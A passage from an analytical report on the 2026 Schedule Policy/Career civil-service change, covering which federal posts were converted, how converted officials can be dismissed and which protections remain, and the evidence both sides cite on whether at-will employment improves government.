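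However, job titles are weak evidence of what people do. A program manager may decide how a nutrition program treats applicants, or may only keep it on schedule. The petitions in which agency heads explained their choices would make this clear in many cases, which is one reason the lawmakers asked for them. A title on the list also does not mean that everyone with that title lost protection. The Department of Justice alone employs more than 10,000 lawyers, which is more than the number of people converted across the whole government.

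### Why the effect is larger than the headcount

Most federal employees kept their protection in June 2026, but many of them now work for someone who lost it. Suppose a political appointee wants an office to drop an inquiry, and the ten analysts working on it object. To dismiss the analysts, the agency would have to bring ten separate cases under chapter 43 or chapter 75. If their supervisor is at-will, the appointee can pressure that one person instead. The supervisor can give the analysts other work, writes their annual appraisals, and begins any disciplinary action against them. Bednar argues that controlling managers makes it easier to control career employees' daily work, and that this is the purpose of the schedule.

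The other common jobs on the list give control over things that every program needs. Budget and grants officers handle money, and procurement officers handle contracts. A lawyer's opinion can block an order or let it proceed throughout an agency. An information technology chief can influence who gets access to an agency's data. Personnel officers process the hiring and firing of everyone else, including colleagues who are still protected.

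At some small agencies, the order converted only two or three jobs. At the Armed Forces Retirement Home, which houses former members of the military, it converted the jobs of human resources officer and chief financial officer. At the US Access Board, which writes accessibility standards for people with disabilities, it converted those of executive director, general counsel and supervisor of technical services.

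The administration can use the same facts in its favor, since an official who controls grants or contracts can stall a program that voters chose, even without a formal say in policy. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, told reporters that the president needs people in senior posts who are "willing and capable" of carrying out his directives. He said that employees could hold any political views as long as these did not interfere with lawful orders.

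That is a reasonable argument for wanting control over such jobs, but it is about who carries out policy, while the policy exclusion concerns who makes it or advocates for it. A Defense Department employee whose supervisors were all on the list told Government Executive that they had "ZERO authority to establish policy" and only carried out what senior leaders had decided. The courts will have to decide whether the exclusion covers people like them.

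The effect can also be overstated. A supervisor who loses protection can still refuse to give in, and an appointee who dismisses one still has to find someone who can run the office. How far the schedule extends a president's control depends on what the 8,000 officials do under pressure, which cannot be learned from a list of their titles.

### A settled limit or a first step

There are two explanations for why the first list was so short. An OPM spokesperson said Trump had chosen to focus on "the most senior level career policy officials". If so, the list reflects a judgment about which jobs need to be at-will, and the estimate of 50,000 was too high. Kupor added that the schedule was not a tool for large layoffs.

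Critics think the administration wanted a list that it could defend in court. Unions and other groups had sued over the schedule, but most of the cases were on hold until Trump named the positions. A GS-15 who runs a division is easier to defend as a policy-maker than a GS-13 analyst. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Civil Service Jolt Crafted With Eye on Legal Challenges* (2026) explained that a smaller list also weakens the claim that Trump needed clearer permission from Congress for such a far-reaching change. Bednar expects the administration to seek a favorable ruling on the senior posts and then use it to convert jobs less connected to policy.

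In June the two explanations fitted the facts about equally well. Officials said they had no immediate plans to add jobs, but that Trump could change his mind. The order kept the petition procedure for adding positions.

Later evidence suggests that the administration had not settled on a limit. In July, NOTUS's *Trump Officials Have Told Agencies to Find More Workers to Make At-Will* reported that the administration was working with every agency to lengthen the list. One employee said their agency had heard "we have to have more!" Another said OPM and the agencies were using AI to search job descriptions for suitable posts. OPM expected to send the White House longer lists by the end of September. A senior official called the work "an internal planning exercise" and said no order was imminent.

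These accounts come mostly from anonymous employees, but Kupor publicly confirmed the main point. He told Bloomberg Law about an "ongoing process" of looking for "other jobs we didn't get in the first go around", as quoted in FEDmanager's *Lawmakers Demand Answers on Schedule Policy/Career as Administration Weighs Converting More Positions*.

The State Department's search shows what kinds of jobs might be converted next. Government Executive's *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (2026) reported in August that the department's personnel officials were using a short questionnaire to screen jobs at GS-13 and GS-14, one or two grades below nearly everyone on the first list. Some questions cover real authority, such as the power to commit the department to a decision. Others are much broader: one covers anyone who drafts documents with policy recommendations,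 and another covers anyone who "develops or reviews" non-public policy memoranda, which many junior foreign policy staff probably do every week. An employee said it was unclear how many "yes" answers would put a job on the list. The department also told staff to update their position descriptions to include all their duties, which could make more jobs appear to qualify.

Job advertisements are further evidence, though less reliable. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government and opposes the schedule, searched the government's jobs website on August 12. In *Undermining independence and eroding transparency*, the group identified 137 advertisements stating that the new employee might or would be in Schedule Policy/Career. At least a dozen were for jobs at GS-13 or below. The advertised jobs included an electronics engineer, a rehabilitation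 counselor for veterans, and staff who conduct audits, answer freedom of information requests or advise administrative law judges.

Some of these advertisements were mistakes. The Transportation Security Administration had marked airport screener jobs, none of which were in the appendix, and told Government Executive that this was an administrative error. Other advertisements were for jobs that might be converted. The International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad, stated that it had submitted several positions to OPM and was waiting for approval. The Energy Department described some jobs as "potentially meeting the requirements". The advertisements therefore show that several agencies were considering converting jobs well below the senior ranks, but they do not show that Trump had agreed to the conversions.

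The timing doesn't fully fit either explanation. Officials would have had little reason to ask for more jobs within weeks if they had thought the senior posts were enough. If they had planned to expand only after winning in court, they could have waited for a ruling before starting a search that employees were likely to leak. Kupor's remark suggests a simpler possibility, that agencies proposed fewer jobs than the White House wanted. Government Executive drew a similar conclusion from the State Department's second search. All three factors may have played a part, since a cautious response from agencies would also have given the administration's lawyers an easier list to defend.

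Trump does not appear to have signed a second placement order by early December 2026, about two months after OPM's lists were due. That fits the official's statement that no order was imminent, but it fits equally well with a decision to wait for the courts. Bednar's explanation, that fear of losing in court kept the first list short, will look much stronger if Trump converts large numbers of GS-13 and GS-14 employees soon after a favorable ruling. It will be hard to defend if he converts them while the cases are still undecided.

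## How a converted official is dismissed and what protection remains

Some of the posts that Trump converted on June 3, 2026 control grants. The holder of one might be a GS-15 official with 18 years' service who runs a grants office and must sign before her agency can cancel a grant. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has published guidance or a model document for nearly every stage between her conversion and her dismissal.

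### From conversion to the termination letter

A converted official became an at-will employee on the day Trump signed the order, up to a week before her agency had to tell her. OPM director Kupor told agencies in a June 8 memo, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), that employees in the listed posts had belonged to the schedule since June 3. She cannot appeal the move. If her duties differ substantially from the listed position description, her agency should give her a different description outside the schedule. Otherwise it has to petition OPM, and the president decides.

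Her agency may also ask her to sign a form. The version in OPM's *Templates* has her acknowledge that she serves at will, that she cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), and that these are "conditions of my continued employment". If she refuses, an official ticks a box marked "Employee declined to sign". OPM's *Questions and Answers on Schedule Policy/Career Final Regulations*, issued in February 2026, told agencies not to act against employees who decline, but the conversion stands whether or not she signs.

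Each agency also needs a removal policy for the schedule. OPM supplied a model in February, the *Template for Executive Branch Agency Policies on Performance-Based and Adverse Actions*, and revised it in June. Under the February text, a supervisor does not have to try a lighter penalty first or give the official a chance to improve, and can disregard the Douglas factors, which MSPB set out in 1981 for judging whether a penalty is reasonable. The agency can dismiss the official "at any time for any reason consistent with mission". The official still gets a performance plan and appraisals, because OPM left those rules in place.

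Suppose a political appointee tells her in October to cancel a group of grants, and she refuses to sign because she believes a statute requires the agency to spend the money. To dismiss her, the agency can use OPM's *Sample Termination Notice to Schedule Policy/Career Employee* (2026), dated June 8. The letter gives the date her employment ends and the legal authority for removing her. It has an optional phrase for poor performance or misconduct, but no space for facts or evidence. The agency also informs her in the letter that she has no right to advance notice, a hearing or an appeal, thanks her for her years of service, and asks her to return its equipment.

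In February, OPM told agencies not to adopt procedures that required advance notice of dismissal. It softened that position in answers dated June 29, writing that agencies "should provide advance notice" unless serious misconduct justifies immediate removal, and that they should contact OPM before dismissing anyone. It set no minimum notice period. It also told agencies to send a single letter instead of using the two-step process of chapters 43 and 75, in which the employee answers a proposal before an official decides. The notice may give the grants official time to find a lawyer or another job, but no formal chance to change the decision.

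OPM recognizes three grounds for dismissal: performance, conduct and "mission-based" reasons. Most of its examples of the third are unsurprising, such as losing a security clearance or a required license, but they also include refusing a "directed geographic reassignment". An agency could therefore order the grants official to a distant office and dismiss her if she refused. A protected employee could at least contest such a removal before MSPB.

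| Stage | Protected official | Converted official |
|---|---|---|
| Chance to improve | Required in performance cases under chapter 43 | Not required |
| Advance notice | Usually at least 30 days | Recommended, with no minimum |
| Reply before the decision | Yes | No |
| Reasons | Specific reasons in writing | Optional mention of performance or misconduct |
| Appeal against the dismissal | MSPB, then a federal appeals court | None under chapters 43 and 75 |
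| Complaint of retaliation | Office of Special Counsel (OSC) and MSPB | The agency's general counsel |

### What she keeps

In February OPM answered "No" to the question of whether agencies can fire these employees for any reason. Federal laws against discrimination by race, sex, religion, age and disability still apply to them, and those who have served in the military keep their reemployment rights. These are the strongest protections she has left, because courts and other bodies outside her agency enforce them. But they would not help her over the grants unless she could show that the agency had dismissed her for a reason those laws forbid.

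Some converted employees may be able to contest a dismissal under a union contract. OPM has told agencies to ask the Federal Labor Relations Authority to decide whether unions may still represent employees in converted posts. OPM expects many of these posts to count as management, so the head of a grants office, for example, probably cannot rely on a contract.

The rules on layoffs also remain. Agencies may not use the schedule to get around them, and OPM wants agencies to decide each dismissal individually, even when a whole group has missed a target. In a layoff, agencies can let converted employees move into other posts in the schedule, which OPM's *Policy Template* (2026) encourages.

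Merit hiring rules mostly concern the dismissed official's successor. The agency must advertise the job, assess applicants by job-related criteria and choose on merit. OPM's *Hiring Procedures for Positions in Schedule Policy/Career*, issued after the June guidance, leaves agencies considerable freedom within those limits. They do not have to score or rank applicants numerically, and they can design a process about as quick and simple as "direct hire", a shortcut for filling certain competitive-service jobs. The reformers of 1883 relied on merit hiring to make political dismissals pointless, so the strictness of these procedures also affects the security of the person in the job.

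She would have difficulty challenging the dismissal in court. In the 2026 rule, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) cited *United States v. Fausto* for the view that employees whom Congress left out of chapter 75 cannot contest a removal in federal district court. A commenter objected that *Fausto* concerned claims under statutes, and OPM replied that it had not applied the case to constitutional claims. She could therefore still argue that the agency violated her constitutional rights, for example by dismissing her for her political beliefs. Justice Connection (2026) warned of such dismissals in *OPM's Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees' Constitutional Rights*, which describes its brief in one of the lawsuits against the rule. She cannot sue under Trump's orders, because each has a clause saying that it gives no one an enforceable right against the government.

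### Complaints to the agency's own lawyers

The grants official would most naturally complain that her agency punished her for refusing an unlawful order. Agencies must still forbid such punishment in their internal rules. The February version of OPM's *Policy Template* for these rules repeats the statutory list of prohibitions, including those on retaliating against whistleblowers and against employees who refuse to break the law.

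Before her conversion, she could have taken the complaint outside her agency, to OSC. Now she has 15 business days to send it to her agency's general counsel. The general counsel decides whether and how to investigate, and appoints an "unbiased" official, normally from the same office, to rule on the complaint. That official should issue a written decision within 60 days of the complaint. The decision becomes final 15 days later and no one can review it after that, but during those 15 days the agency can let its head or its general counsel reopen the case and decide it anew.

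Critics call this self-policing, and OPM's model policies support that criticism. The general counsel's office helps the supervisor document a dismissal under the model removal policy, and the same office judges under the complaint procedure whether that dismissal was retaliation. If the complainant wins, an agency head who wanted her dismissed may be able to overturn the result. The lawyers who hear complaints may also be at-will themselves, since many agency lawyers were on the June list.

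Retaliation would also be harder to prove. Aquino, the airport security screener, won his case because MSPB could compare his treatment with his colleagues'. An employee who uses OPM's complaint procedure submits the documents she already has, and the template gives her no right to obtain her colleagues' records.

An agency may add a general grievance procedure, but OPM does not require one. In the February version of OPM's *Policy Template* for grievances, a dismissed employee has seven days to file, and the agency normally decides within 30 days. She cannot demand documents or a hearing, and no one outside the agency can review the outcome.

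OPM (2026) replies that the prohibitions are the same and only the enforcement has changed, with employing agencies taking over from OSC. "The whistleblower protections are there," Kupor told reporters (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*, 2026). OPM's template forbids retaliation against people who complain, and officials who break the rules risk dismissal. Converted employees can also still report wrongdoing to OSC, an inspector general or Congress. The administration can also argue that Congress left policy posts out of section 2302, so the agency rules give converted employees protection that the statute does not.

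This fairly answers the claim that retaliation is now permitted, but it does not address who decides. The procedure may work reasonably well against a supervisor with a private grudge, because the agency's leaders have little reason to protect him. It is much less likely to work if the leaders ordered the dismissal themselves, as they might after a gatekeeper blocked something they wanted.

### Severance, bonuses and the planned award

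Executive Order 14410 made career employees in the schedule eligible for severance pay, which political appointees in Schedules C and G do not get. Under the general federal formula, the grants official would receive 26 weeks' pay for her 18 years of service, or more if she is over 40. But she would get no severance if the agency gives poor performance or misconduct as the basis for her dismissal in its written notice, according to the order's text in the Federal Register.

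A protected employee removed for misconduct loses severance too, but her agency has to be ready to prove the misconduct. A converted official loses severance if the termination letter includes the optional phrase, and she cannot appeal to MSPB to have the phrase removed. Dismissal for cause also rules out the early retirement open to some employees who lose their jobs involuntarily.

The agency could therefore bargain with her by offering to omit the phrase if she leaves without protest. It could also offer to let her retire instead of being dismissed, if she has the age and service to qualify. OPM encourages agencies to allow up to 30 days for a retirement requested after a termination notice, but forbids them to keep someone on for more than 90 days solely so that they can retire.

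Trump also told each agency to set aside a separate bonus pool for employees in the schedule, and told OPM to begin writing rules for a presidential award. He set no amount for either and said only that they should reward "outstanding" work. The legal basis for the award would be a section of the U.S. Code that lets the president pay cash for an employee's "superior accomplishment" or other personal effort. These payments partly replace incentives that the schedule takes away. For example, agencies cannot offer new recruits to these posts a recruitment or relocation bonus, and some senior specialists lose their eligibility for the existing Presidential Rank Awards.

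The American Federation of Government Employees, a union that is suing over the schedule, objects that employees who carry out the administration's objectives could receive bonuses while "anyone deemed insubordinate could be fired", as reported by the American Institute of Physics in its science policy news. OPM is open about wanting to influence behavior. In the 2026 rule, it called for an "incentive architecture" that rewards officials for carrying out the president's priorities accurately.

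Many private employers combine bonuses with at-will employment, and the arrangement could reward good work in most of these jobs. It suits gatekeepers less well because their job sometimes requires them to refuse. If the grants official correctly refuses to sign, she keeps her agency from breaking the law, but the people she obstructed may decide her bonus. She therefore has a financial reason to sign even if she thinks no one would dismiss her for refusing.

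### Dismissals up to December 2026

No dismissal under Schedule Policy/Career appears to have become public by early December 2026, six months after the first conversions. Bednar had named immediate removals as the first thing to watch for, and wrote that unexplained ones would confirm the worst fears about the schedule. The apparent lack of reported dismissals is some evidence against a rapid purge, because unions already in court would almost certainly have noticed if agencies had dismissed hundreds of senior officials.

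It is much weaker evidence about smaller numbers of dismissals. According to OPM, the Department of Health and Human Services removed 5, 4 and 7 tenured career employees for poor performance in fiscal years 2022, 2023 and 2024, out of a workforce of 90,000. At that rate, agencies would remove about one of the 8,000 converted officials every two years. Even at ten times that rate, they would remove only two or three in six months.

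A few dismissals could easily have gone unreported, since the administration has published little even about the conversions. A termination letter goes to the employee, and a record of it goes into her personnel file. If she retires after receiving the letter, her agency has to record that it had proposed to dismiss her, but the public sees only a retirement. OPM should know roughly how many officials have been dismissed, because it asks agencies to consult it first, but it does not appear to have published a figure.

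Agencies may also have been avoiding dismissals under the schedule. Bednar thought the lawsuits might make the administration cautious, and a long-serving official dismissed without explanation would be a sympathetic plaintiff. The administration could also dismiss career officials without using the schedule, including through letters citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. Chuzi (2026), a lawyer for dismissed employees, discusses these letters in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*. Even a complete count of dismissals would leave out any officials who gave in to pressure to keep their jobs.

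## Does easier dismissal make government better or worse?

Supporters and critics of Schedule Policy/Career both say they want better government, but they often mean different things by it. They may mean competence (how well agencies do their work), responsiveness (whether officials carry out elected leaders' lawful policies), or officials' willingness to refuse those leaders' illegal orders. Easier dismissal could improve one of these and harm another. For example, an official who fears for her job may be quicker to carry out a lawful policy she dislikes, but she may also be quicker to obey an illegal order.

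### The argument from elections

The administration's main argument is that easier dismissal makes career officials more responsive to the elected president. Congress leaves many decisions to the executive branch, under what the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) estimates are hundreds of thousands of provisions of law. No president can make them all, so career officials make many of them when they draft regulations, choose grant recipients or decide which companies to inspect. Voters who dislike the results can replace the president but not these officials. They changed the party in the White House at four of the five elections from 2008 to 2024. If an official can stall a policy that won an election and still keep her job, voters have less say over policy than they had a right to expect. OPM also makes a constitutional version of this argument, based on the president alone holding the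 executive power.

The argument for easier dismissal applies even to honest, hard-working officials. OPM cites the economist William Niskanen, who argued in 1971 that officials try to enlarge their bureau's budget because it brings the bureau power and prestige. OPM also points out that career officials largely decide one another's promotions, so carrying out a president's priorities well may do little for a career. A conscientious official could therefore come to put her agency's habits first, and the risk of dismissal would give her a reason to attend to the president's priorities. Bannan (2026) makes a similar case in *OPM's Final "Schedule Policy/Career" Rule is Published*, written for Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for limited government. He warns that officials whom no administration can remove come to act as a "Fourth Branch" of government.

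In its proposal for the new schedule, the Office of Personnel Management (2025) also said it expected agencies to dismiss mainly poor performers, corrupt officials and people who obstruct policy. It did not expect a purge, arguing that drafting a regulation takes considerable experience and that a president who dismissed capable drafters because of their party would cripple his own program.

Opponents reply that officials also owe loyalty to the programs Congress has enacted, including those a new president dislikes. OPM answers that Congress and the courts already check the president, and that the Constitution gives the civil service no such role. Piper (2026), in *What Schedule Policy/Career means for the federal workforce*, objects that the administration's reasoning would make nearly every federal employee at-will, because nearly all of them help to execute the law.

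OPM's point about incentives is a good reason to doubt that a president would dismiss thousands of useful people. It is a weaker reason to expect him to keep gatekeepers, because he may consider an official who correctly blocks his order worse than useless. The argument from elections does not by itself justify at-will employment, because federal law already lets an agency remove an official who defies a lawful policy if it can prove what she did. The administration must also argue that removal for cause is too difficult to rely on and that resistance is common enough to matter.

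### How hard it is to remove someone

The administration's best-known figures come from the Merit Systems Protection Board's (MSPB) 2016 Merit Principles Survey of federal employees. Only 41 percent of supervisors were confident that they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and 26 percent for poor performance. Trump cited this research in his January 2025 order, and OPM cited it along with several other results.

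| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merit Principles Survey, 2016 | Federal employees | Fewer than a quarter thought their organization dealt effectively with poor performers |
| OPM's Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey | Federal employees | 40 to 56 percent, depending on the year, said poor performers in their unit stay and keep underperforming |
| Princeton and Vanderbilt researchers | Federal executives | 64 percent said agencies rarely or never reassign or dismiss underperforming managers, and 70 percent said so of other staff |
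| Government Business Council | Federal employees | 11 percent said their agency fires poor performers who do not improve after counseling, and nearly 80 percent said procedures and appeals discourage removals |

Dismissals are also rare. Among permanent full-time employees with more than two years' service, OPM counted about 4,000 a year for performance or misconduct, or about a quarter of one percent of that group. *Radical Civil Service Reform Is Not Radical* (Glock and Mukherjee, 2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, estimates that a removal takes 6 to 12 months, not counting any appeal.

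OPM's most striking example is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Outside investigators found that male supervisors there had pressed junior women for sexual favors in exchange for help with their careers. The agency's anti-harassment program received 92 complaints between 2015 and 2023, which led to two suspensions, two reprimands, and no demotions or removals. Employees told the investigators that the agency acted only in "air-tight" cases, because it feared losing in court.

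Critics questioned almost every part of this evidence in their comments on the proposal. They argued that surveys about poor performers do not show how many there are, since everyone in a large office may be thinking of the same colleague. They also pointed to other answers in the 2024 Viewpoint Survey, in which about 83 percent of employees said their unit produced high-quality work always or most of the time, and only about 3 percent said rarely or never. The Office of Personnel Management replied that work units are usually small, so a great many of them must have poor performers.

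Both points can be right. If every unit had ten people and half of the units had one poor performer each, only 5 percent of employees would be poor performers. That is far below the estimate of one in four that employees gave the National Commission on Public Service, which OPM also cites, but it would still be about twenty times the share of tenured employees whom agencies dismiss each year.

Commenters also disputed the cause, blaming weak support from senior managers, understaffed personnel offices and poor training. They noted that the FDIC investigators had listed ten root causes. OPM answered that it had never called the removal procedures the only cause, and that decades of recommendations for better training had achieved little. On delay, one commenter pointed out that MSPB's judges took an average of 130 days to decide a case in fiscal year 2024. OPM replied that that figure covered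 only the first stage, and that an appeal to the full board takes much longer, especially when the board has too few members to act.

The critics' strongest point is that these surveys cover the whole workforce, while the schedule applies to a small group near the top. OPM responded that a poor performer in a policy job can damage an entire agency. That is a good reason to care more about senior officials' performance, but it does not show that many of them perform badly or that agencies cannot remove those who do.

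OPM's proposal described two senior officials whom MSPB had ordered agencies to reinstate. One was Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, whom OPM presented as having a record of "repeated, proven misconduct". OPM said little about why she won. She had told a newspaper that her force was understaffed, and in 2011 the board found that whistleblower law protected what she had said. Her case is a poor example of a system that shields bad managers, but it shows fairly well how an outside appeal can protect a whistleblower.

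Overall, the surveys are good evidence that managers find removal slow and often do not attempt it. Piper (2026), who opposes the schedule, accepts this in *At-Will Employment*, a report for the Partnership for Public Service. He calls the present system "overly complex and burdensome" and cites the 2021 Merit Principles Survey, in which 31 percent of employees thought their organization dealt effectively with poor performers.

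### Resistance to lawful policy

Resistance is harder to measure than poor performance because, as OPM acknowledged, most of it happens in private. OPM relied on individual cases, press reports, academic work and a poll.

One of its better-documented cases concerns a lawsuit the Justice Department brought against Yale University during Trump's first term, accusing it of discriminating against Asian and white applicants. Political appointees reported that career lawyers in the section that normally handles such cases would not help, so the department's leaders assigned lawyers from other offices. OPM checked the public record and found that none of the section's career lawyers had signed the complaint or appeared in the case. That fits the appointees' account, but the record would look the same if the leaders had chosen to bypass the section.

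Appointees in the Education Department made a similar complaint, saying they had to draft their regulations on sex discrimination in schools largely by themselves. Some commenters doubted this until the department confirmed it in its own comment on the proposal. The Office of Personnel Management considered that enough to settle the matter. However, the department commented under the same president whose earlier appointees had made the complaint, so its confirmation is not independent evidence.

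OPM's main academic example is a 1988 study by the political scientist B. Dan Wood. President Ronald Reagan had campaigned on deregulation, and his head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted less enforcement, but Wood found that career staff enforced clean air rules more strictly. A commenter objected that the agency had no Senate-confirmed head when this happened, and that the administration later changed its policy. OPM replied that an acting head had been in charge, and that staff zeal still limited the administration's influence after the Senate confirmed a new head.

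The EPA case also raises a problem for the argument from elections. The staff were enforcing a law that an elected Congress had passed, so they were not obviously unresponsive to voters. But a president has wide discretion over how strictly to enforce a law, and inspectors who override a lawful instruction take that discretion for themselves. The case would be different if the instruction had been to stop doing something the statute required.

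The poll comes closest to measuring how common resistance might be. Federal employees in the Washington area who earned more than $75,000 were asked what they would do if Trump gave them a legal order that they thought was bad policy. Forty-five percent said they would follow it, and 46 percent said they would do what they thought best. Among those who had voted for Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, 17 percent said they would follow it.

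These numbers are high, and the question usefully specified that the order was legal. But people may not do what they tell a pollster they would, and "what they thought best" could include arguing with a superior or resigning. The income threshold also included many people well below GS-15, the grade that dominates the June list. The poll is better evidence of how these employees felt about Trump than of how many would defy him at work.

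One commenter complained that OPM had not named any case in which the administration met resistance, tried to use the existing procedures and failed. OPM answered that widespread resistance shows the procedures do not work. This does not follow, because the procedures might have worked if anyone had used them. The surveys of supervisors give OPM's argument some support, since they suggest why managers might not try.

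OPM and its critics agree that most career employees carry out policies they dislike. The cases show that a minority sometimes do not, but not how large that minority is. They also show that this can delay an administration's work, since appointees have to write rules themselves or find other lawyers. Some cases also involve a dispute about the law. OPM lists, for instance, a federal administrative judge who announced that she would not help carry out executive orders she considered illegal, which counts as resistance only if the orders were lawful.

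### At-will employment in the states

Several states have made most of their employees at-will, which offers a more direct test than surveys of federal managers. By Piper's count, at least 34 states have some at-will employees and seven have broad at-will systems. Supporters of the schedule most often cite three:

- Texas abolished its Merit Council in 1985 and made all of its employees at-will at once.
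- Georgia made everyone it hired after July 1, 1996 at-will, under a Democratic governor, Zell Miller. During the debate, the leader of the state senate displayed more than 1,100 pages of paperwork that he said the state had needed to fire one employee.
- Florida made its supervisors at-will in 2001, under a law called Service First, and left most other staff protected.

Glock and Mukherjee conclude that the results were positive or at worst neutral. They rely partly on a 2002 study of these three states, which found that agencies fired people considerably faster after the reforms and found no convincing evidence of widespread abuse. Florida's personnel directors praised Service First in interviews in 2010. In Georgia, the state personnel office reported no lawsuits over improper firing in the first five years. (Many employees there still had their old protection, however, because the law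 applied only to new hires.)

Glock and Mukherjee also cite dismissal rates from Utah, where the state auditor compared protected employees with other staff in 2010. Agencies dismissed 0.3 percent of protected employees for cause each year and 1.93 percent of the others, close to the rate in private companies. Applied to the 8,000 converted federal officials, Utah's rates would mean about 24 dismissals a year with protection and about 154 without it. This is fairly strong evidence that at-will employment makes dismissal more common, but it does not show whether the additional people deserved to be dismissed.

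Critics draw the opposite conclusion from much the same research. *At-Will Employment in the States* (Kim and Kellough 2014) analyzes a 2010 survey of agency personnel directors in six states, including Georgia and Florida. Glock and Mukherjee quote its finding that directors were more likely to agree with positive statements about at-will employment than with negative ones. Piper reports from the same survey that fewer than 20 percent of the directors thought at-will employees were more productive. Both findings can be true, because directors can like a system that makes their own work easier without believing that it makes employees more productive.

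Piper collected other surveys with similar findings. Only 23.5 percent of Georgia's state employees thought the reform had made the workforce more productive and responsive to the public. In four at-will states, more than 30 percent of personnel professionals agreed that agencies sometimes fire competent employees to make room for people with friends or connections in government. A similar share in Georgia said their own agency had dismissed people for political reasons.

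Most of this evidence is opinion, as Piper acknowledges. Critics who object that OPM's surveys record only perceptions are therefore relying on perceptions too. A director who agrees that political firings "sometimes" happen may know of one case or fifty. States also tended to change pay, hiring and job classification in the same law, so even real improvements might not be due to at-will employment.

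The political scientist Ben Goehring found that Florida's governor, Jeb Bush, and his appointees removed at-will employees from the state's education department after a reorganization in 2001 brought it more firmly under the governor's control. Goehring suggests that executives use weaker protection to clear out "strategically important positions". Florida may be the closest parallel to the federal schedule, because it made supervisors at-will and left most of their subordinates protected. Supporters could say that Bush was doing what voters had elected him to do. The finding is evidence of how much control an executive gains, but it doesn't show whether the department's work got better or worse.

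The federal schedule also differs from the state reforms in two ways that make the states' record less reassuring. Outside Texas, the states with broad systems typically let existing employees keep their protection until they changed jobs or got promoted, while Trump's June order converted people already in their posts. Most of these states have also had long periods of one-party government. Glock and Mukherjee reply that party control changed completely in Texas and Georgia without a wave of political firings. But control shifted to the Republicans once in each state and stayed there. The presidency has changed parties four times since 2001, so officials in Washington would face new and possibly hostile leaders much more often.

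### Studies of staffing and performance

Researchers have better data on how agencies perform under different kinds of managers. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, with which President George W. Bush's budget office rated federal programs from 0 to 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results. Programs under politically appointed bureau chiefs scored systematically lower than programs under chiefs from the civil service.

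Lewis traced the difference to experience. Career chiefs had worked longer in the bureaus they ran and stayed longer in the job. Nextgov's *Princeton study says federal careerists make better managers* (2005), which covered an earlier version of the research, reported that appointees had more education and more varied careers, but that this did not make them better managers.

Lewis's *Web Appendix for "Testing Pendleton's Premise"* (2011) discusses three weaknesses in the comparison. Some programs had missing data. Presidents might also send appointees to agencies that are already in trouble, in which case low scores would be a reason for the appointment, not a result of it. Some appointees may want a program to fail because their president opposes it. If so, a low score could be a sign of responsiveness to the president.

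Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, used the same ratings for 1,016 programs and divided the appointees by background. Programs scored lower under appointees from the president's campaign or party than under other appointees or career executives. In the abstract, which The Monkey Cage reprinted in *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013), they add that such appointments give presidents political capital and "arguably" improve accountability, neither of which the ratings measure.

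Neither study tested what happens when a career manager becomes at-will. Conversion doesn't change an official's experience, so if experience is what matters, the schedule will lower performance to the extent that it makes experienced people leave sooner or discourages good candidates from applying. There is some evidence that it might. Piper reports that between 1998 and 2007, at-will employees in Mississippi's state government quit at an average annual rate 26 percent higher than that of protected colleagues. OPM expects little effect, because federal benefits are generous and most competing employers also offer only at-will jobs.

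The most useful study for the administration is by the economists Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), they matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They then examined contracts that procurement officers had supervised. Because these officers usually stay on when the presidency changes hands, the economists could compare the same person's work under a president of her own party and under one of the other party. Under the other party's president, cost overruns were about 8 percent larger and delays were longer. (The 8 percent is an increase in the overruns, and a much smaller share of the total cost.)

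This supports OPM's claim that political disagreement affects how career employees work, even in a fairly technical job. OPM's proposal draws on such research when it says that "misaligned" employees perform less effectively. But Spenkuch and his colleagues attribute the effect mainly to lower morale, which is different from deliberate obstruction. The threat of dismissal might make a discouraged officer work harder, or it might discourage her further. Replacing her would remove the disagreement, but the government would lose her experience, and her successor could disagree with the next president. The study does not compare these effects, so it partly supports each side.

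Evidence from Brazil suggests that replacing staff can make public services worse. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco compared towns where the governing party narrowly lost the mayoral election with towns where it narrowly won, which should otherwise be much alike. After a change of party, more headmasters and teachers left their posts in town-run schools, and pupils there scored 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower on standardized tests. There was no similar drop at schools outside the mayor's control in the same towns.

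The Brazilian study separates cause from effect better than the American ratings do, because a narrow election result is close to chance. But it is further from the federal case, because the new mayors could bring in their own people, while the schedule keeps merit hiring, at least formally. The study is therefore a warning about what might happen if a president used the schedule to replace officials in large numbers.

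No one has had time to measure the schedule itself in this way. A primer on Schedule F in the *Democracy Reform Primer Series*, written before any agency had converted a job, explained that researchers could only reason from similar reforms. That was still largely true six months after the first conversions. The main reports of 2025 and 2026 on each side, by Glock and Mukherjee and by Piper, both rely on evidence from the states. A good study would compare converted officials with similar officials who stayed protected. Researchers would need the unpublished headcounts and grades to do this, and they would have to separate the schedule's effects from those of the government's other staff cuts since January 2025.

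### Evidence on unlawful orders

These studies offer very little evidence on whether at-will officials would refuse an unlawful order. A program can be well run, on time and within budget while its manager approves something illegal. In the ratings Lewis used, a manager who spent six months resisting an unlawful instruction might even have scored worse than one who gave in.

The closest evidence comes from the state surveys. In two surveys Piper cites, between 53 and 60 percent of personnel professionals in at-will states agreed that the system helps make employees conform to agency heads' goals. Supporters can count this as success, since responsiveness requires it, but the question did not distinguish lawful goals from unlawful ones. In Mississippi, nearly 40 percent of personnel directors said that at-will employment discourages employees from freely objecting to instructions, and nearly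 30 percent said it discourages them from reporting wrongdoing.

| Study | What it bears on | How it differs from the federal schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Competence | Compares appointees with career managers, while converted officials are still career managers |
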